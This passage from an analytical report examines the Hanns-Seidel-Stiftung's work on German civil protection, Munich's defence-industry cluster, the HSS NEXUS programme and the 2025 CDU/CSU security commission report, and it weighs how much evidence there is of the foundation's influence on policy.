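The armed forces may have equipment that local police lack, which is an argument for letting them help more often. But they are kept separate from the police to prevent a government from using soldiers against its own citizens, and that reason still applies. Germany could also give the police better equipment and clearer powers against drones, which would solve part of the problem without sending soldiers.

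### Civil protection as part of defence

Peter Wachler, a member of the Bavarian state parliament, told the same delegation that technology and defence spending do not create security by themselves. A community must also keep working in a crisis. For example, firefighters must be able to do their jobs when the electricity or the phone network fails or an access road is blocked. Cyberattacks usually stay below the threshold of military conflict, so local services may have to deal with the consequences long before soldiers do. For this reason, Wachler considered Bavaria's many volunteers an important strength.

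Helmut Dotzler, a general who used to command the Bundeswehr's regional headquarters in Bavaria, wanted every citizen to feel responsible for defence. Ostermeier adds that the lack of this attitude makes it harder for the Bundeswehr to recruit. Luxembourg's participants described school courses in first aid and mental health, and a national website on preparing for emergencies. They said people there were well informed but still found it hard to follow the advice.

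Benjamin Hahn (not to be confused with Florian Hahn), who heads the division for the constitution, European integration and internal security at the foundation's Academy, makes a fuller case for civil protection. In *Der Zivilschutz in der sicherheitspolitischen Zeitenwende* ("Civil Protection at the Turning Point in Security Policy"), Hahn (2026) writes that Russia could be capable of attacking a NATO member by 2029, but that Germany is already in a hybrid conflict with it. He considers civil protection an essential part of deterrence, presumably because an attacker gains less from cutting off power or water if the population can cope. A state that visibly fails to protect people would also confirm the claim that it no longer works.

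According to Hahn, many citizens and politicians still imagine war as they did during the Cold War, so they misjudge what new technology makes possible. The federal civil protection agency (BBK) prepares risk analyses with realistic attack scenarios and recommendations, but the responsible authorities pay too little attention to them. The analyses also do not yet deal systematically with hybrid threats.

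Hahn does not want to rebuild the system from scratch. His main proposals are:

- The authorities should use the BBK's analyses as the basis for their preparations.
- Germany needs permanent coordination structures that stay the same in peacetime and in a crisis. Other states should consider a civil protection office like the one that Bavaria set up in 2026.
- Lawmakers should fix specific gaps, for example in the rules on supply chains and on access to data in wartime.
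- The government should repair shelters only where they suit current threats, or support protected rooms in people's homes.

*Kein Bevölkerungsschutz ohne die Bevölkerung* ("No Civil Protection without the Population"; Hahn and Chepka, 2026) focuses on what citizens can do for themselves. Fewer than half of Germans have made specific preparations for a disaster or war, according to the BBK, and only 39% trust the state to help them effectively. Low trust does not lead people to prepare more, because many doubt that anything they do would make a difference, particularly in a war.

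The authorities often underestimate the public. They fear panic and uncoordinated help, so they give instructions and expect people to follow them. Hahn and Chepka cite disaster research showing that people mostly cooperate and help one another, as they did after the 2021 flood in the Ahr valley in western Germany. If the state ignores this capacity, professional services may be overwhelmed while willing helpers have nothing to do. A flood is an imperfect guide to war, though, because an enemy can strike repeatedly and spread false instructions.

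Hahn and Chepka therefore want the authorities to communicate with citizens instead of only issuing warnings. Local governments should monitor social media in a crisis to learn what is happening and to answer questions. They need staff and regular exercises for this. Schools should teach pupils how to understand warnings, give first aid and act in an emergency. Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria's neighbour, already holds a yearly disaster preparedness day for sixth-grade pupils.

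They also warn that talking too much about possible damage can frighten people or make them stop listening, so every warning should come with practical advice. At the June 2026 panel, Andrius Avizius of the NATO Parliamentary Assembly raised a similar concern about alarmist messages. Van Rij, by contrast, wants governments to publish more intelligence about the Russian threat to win support for defence spending. The two approaches are compatible if governments also tell people what they can do about the threat, but information that wins support for defence spending may not persuade people to store water and batteries.

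## How is it connected to Munich's security community and to policymakers?

The foundation brings politicians together with soldiers, researchers and defence companies, many of them based in or near Munich. It also has a direct connection to national party politics through Andrea Rotter, who helped write a security report for CDU and CSU members of parliament shortly before the 2025 election. The foundation can reach these people, but that is not evidence that it has changed any decision.

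### Three days in Munich

The Benelux delegation that discussed drones and policing with Bavaria's interior ministry was in Munich for a wider programme on the region's defence industry, titled "European Security and Strategic Sovereignty: The Defence Ecosystem of the Greater Munich Area". The foundation's Brussels office had invited the eight young politicians and security experts for 15 to 17 July 2026, shortly after NATO's summit in Ankara.

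According to Ostermeier, the visitors met academics from the Technical University of Munich and the Metis Institute, a Bundeswehr research institute. They discussed new technology, cooperation between industry, the military and universities, and strategic foresight (systematic thinking about possible future threats). A drone manufacturer gave them a background briefing. They also met officials from the Bavarian State Chancellery (the minister-president's office) and representatives of the Munich Security Conference, the annual meeting of political leaders and security experts.

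The foundation wanted to show them how closely these institutions work together. Ostermeier describes a "dynamic ecosystem" of armed forces, large companies, start-ups and universities, and argues that Germany and Europe must use technological innovation more deliberately because of Russia, China and uncertain relations with the United States. In such a cluster, a drone start-up can, for example, hire graduates from a local university, show its prototype to officers nearby and find a larger company to help build it.

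Ostermeier names only two of the people the delegation met, Peter Wachler and Helmut Dotzler, and both spoke mainly about civil preparedness. Dotzler was also generally positive about how Germany was carrying out the *Zeitenwende*, the change in defence policy announced in 2022. Ostermeier does not name the drone company or report what its staff, the academics or the conference's representatives said. Some of these omissions may be deliberate, since people often give background briefings on condition that nobody quotes them. Either way, the article is better evidence of the foundation's contacts than of what the visitors learned about military technology.

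### The Bavarian setting

Ostermeier writes that Bavaria generates about a third of the value added by Germany's defence industry (the value of what companies produce minus what they buy from others). He adds that Greater Munich has Germany's largest drone cluster and that the region has attracted a large share of the country's investment in defence technology. He gives no source or year for these claims, so they are best treated as the foundation's own description of the region.

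The article partly promotes Bavaria. For example, Ostermeier calls the Munich Security Conference the world's largest gathering of heads of state and government, diplomats and security experts, although far more of these leaders attend the UN General Assembly.

Ostermeier says that many Bundeswehr officers also work in the region, and that Grafenwöhr, in northern Bavaria, has the largest US Army base outside the United States. He thinks this military presence makes it easier for industry and the armed forces to cooperate.

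Bavarian law also encourages such cooperation. Ostermeier reports that a Bavarian Military Support Act has promoted civilian cooperation with the Bundeswehr since 2024, and that Bavaria has no "civil clauses", the rules that bar military research at some universities elsewhere in Germany. The act forbids Bavarian universities to restrict their research to civilian uses.

Ostermeier calls civil clauses controversial but does not explain why anyone supports them. Supporters argue that universities should not help develop weapons, and that military secrecy conflicts with the free publication of research. Opponents reply that much research is dual-use. For example, software that helps a rescue drone fly without satellite navigation could also help an attack drone. This is a good argument against banning basic research because of what others might do with it, but it is much weaker when a university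 carries out a project specifically for an arms manufacturer, because the military purpose is clear from the start.

The Technical University and the Bundeswehr University Munich have formed a "Security and Defence Alliance". According to Ostermeier, they are building an innovation hub with large companies and start-ups. The Bundeswehr also opened a defence innovation centre in 2026, probably the one Helbig lists among the government's procurement reforms. Ostermeier reports no products or research results from the alliance or the centre, and both may be too new to have produced many.

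The foundation can also attract senior foreign politicians to its own events in Munich. It announced Greenland's foreign minister, Vivian Motzfeldt, as the keynote speaker at a women's breakfast in the Munich Residenz, according to Presseportal's *40 News von Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung e.V* (2026). The announcement's headline does not mention the Munich Security Conference, so it does not show whether the two events were linked.

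### HSS NEXUS and its patron

In September 2025 the foundation started HSS NEXUS, a one-year programme for future leaders in foreign, security and defence policy. Participants have more time to get to know one another and the people they meet than they would on a three-day visit. Any effect on policy will probably come slowly, as participants move into more senior jobs.

The programme's patron is Thomas Erndl, a CSU politician and the defence spokesman of the CDU/CSU group in the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Because the group is now part of the governing majority, he is well placed to take up ideas he hears at the foundation. But a patron mainly lends his name and contacts, and does not necessarily decide what the programme teaches.

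The foundation had already published an article by Erndl and Pichler during the pandemic, in *Deutsche Außenpolitik nach Corona* ("German Foreign Policy after Covid"), on how far Europe could safely depend on international markets and factories in the Far East. The foundation's guests in Brussels were still discussing much the same question in 2026.

### The 2025 report for the CDU and CSU

Rotter and Erndl both sat on a commission that the CDU/CSU group set up in May 2024, while in opposition. The group called it an *Enquete* commission, a term that usually refers to the Bundestag's cross-party inquiries, but this one belonged to the group alone. It had 14 members of the Bundestag, two Members of the European Parliament and ten outside experts.

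The commission planned to meet every month until June 2025, but the federal government collapsed in November 2024. The commission therefore held only four working meetings and published its report, *Frieden und Sicherheit in Europa* (2025), on 24 January 2025, a month before the early election. The report's full English title is "Peace and security in Europe – recognizing, containing and countering threats".

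*Peace and security in Europe* (Röttgen, Silberhorn and colleagues, 2025) lists Rotter among the members who compiled it, along with Erndl, Carlo Masala of the Bundeswehr University and Benedikt Franke, the chief executive of the Munich Security Conference. This was a larger role than giving evidence at one meeting. But the report says at the beginning that the outside members spoke for themselves and not for their institutions, so it does not represent the foundation's position.

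It is also unclear what Rotter contributed. The published agendas list no talk by her, though they include talks by Masala on Germany's leadership role and by Haya Schulmann, a professor of cybersecurity in Frankfurt, on cyberattacks. The report makes no recommendations on the military use of space, the subject of Rotter's most detailed proposals. She may have had more influence on the passages about NATO, or in discussions that the agendas do not record.

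### What the report recommends on technology and cyber

Röttgen and colleagues say little about AI in the report. They write that drones and AI have great potential that Germany has not fully used, and that developing a broader European defence industry could help the German economy grow. To expand production, they want the government to guarantee purchases, let companies manufacture weapons for stock and approve new factories faster. Like the speakers in Brussels a year later, they treat AI mainly as an industrial opportunity. They do not say what the Bundeswehr should use AI for or propose limits on autonomous weapons.

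Its analysis of mobile networks is more detailed. Chinese components made up 60% of Germany's 5G network, compared with 25% across the EU. Manufacturers need access to their equipment for updates and maintenance, so no inspection can rule out later sabotage or espionage. The buyer therefore has to trust the manufacturer, but Chinese law requires companies such as Huawei to cooperate with the security services.

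The telecommunications companies had agreed with the previous government to stop using Huawei's management system for the access network from 2029. Röttgen and colleagues consider this inadequate because Huawei's software could remain in the antennas. They also object to competition rules based only on the lowest price, and want an EU industrial policy that gives Ericsson and Nokia a chance against subsidised Chinese rivals.

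Their main proposals on cyberattacks and other hybrid threats are:

- The constitution should recognise a "hybrid state" between war and peace, with clear responsibilities for each authority.
- A national defence centre should combine reports of cyberattacks, disinformation and disruptions to services such as energy and water in one real-time picture. Its analysts would assess how serious an incident is, which would determine the response.
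- Germany should develop a doctrine and a legal basis for "active cyber defence". New powers could go to the federal cybersecurity office, the foreign intelligence service or the Bundeswehr.
- A National Security Council in the Chancellery should coordinate foreign policy and check whether ministries carry out the national security strategy.

The defence centre addresses a problem, since an attack may look like an isolated fault to each authority that sees only part of it. The constitutional proposal is riskier because hybrid attacks happen all the time, so an intermediate state with special powers could become permanent unless the constitution defined when it ends. Röttgen and colleagues do not propose such a limit.

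Active cyber defence has a similar difficulty. The report argues that Germany depends too heavily on partners with offensive capabilities, such as the United States and Britain, but acknowledges that the authorities often cannot tell at first who is behind an attack. A quick counterattack could therefore hit the wrong target, such as a hospital computer that the attacker has taken over. Röttgen and colleagues want NATO or the EU to coordinate how allies identify attackers and respond, which should reduce mistakes but will take time.

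Like Benjamin Hahn and Chepka at the foundation, they want schools to help prepare the population, and they propose a compulsory "anti-disinformation driving license" for sixth- or seventh-grade pupils.

### Access and influence

Friedrich Merz, who led the parliamentary group at the time, wrote in the foreword that the report provided valuable input for the group's future work, which falls short of adopting its recommendations. Merz became chancellor in May 2025, and his government created a National Security Council that August. However, the CDU/CSU group had already called for such a council in 2008, so its creation is weak evidence that the commission influenced the government, and even weaker evidence that Rotter did.

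Better evidence would be an idea that the foundation proposed before the party did, together with a draft law or a decision-maker's account that traces it to the foundation. The Munich visit, HSS NEXUS and the commission's report do not provide this.

Policymakers can also influence the foundation. Markus Söder, who sits on its board, leads the state government that introduced the 2024 act on the Bundeswehr. Two years later, the foundation presented that act to foreign readers as one of Bavaria's strengths.

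On a favourable reading, this closeness lets the foundation learn from people who know how defence works in practice. Generals and small suppliers can explain which rules get in their way, problems that researchers who rely on published documents may never hear about. The foundation can then introduce these generals and suppliers to politicians who could solve the problems.

A critic could say that the foundation depends on the goodwill of the companies, ministries and politicians it works with. Defence companies benefit from higher spending, ministries want to look competent, and politicians from the CSU, the party associated with the foundation, sit on its board. Staff may therefore avoid questions that would embarrass these groups, even if nobody tells them to.

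In 2026 the Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung published a paper by Rotter whose title asks whether Germany's ambitions for its defence industry are becoming reality. According to the catalogue summary, years of underfunding have left critical gaps in the Bundeswehr's capabilities and in industrial production, but the government has taken important measures. In the same year Benjamin Hahn criticised weaknesses in civil protection. Civil protection is partly the responsibility of the federal interior ministry, whose minister, Alexander Dobrindt, is on the foundation's board. So the foundation's staff can criticise policy in areas that its own board members are responsible for.

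They seem more likely to question how well the government carries out defence policy than the policy's aims. Ostermeier's article on the Munich visit, for example, mentions slow arms production and the Bundeswehr's difficulty in recruiting volunteers, but no meeting with anyone who opposes military research at universities or doubts the benefits of a larger defence industry.
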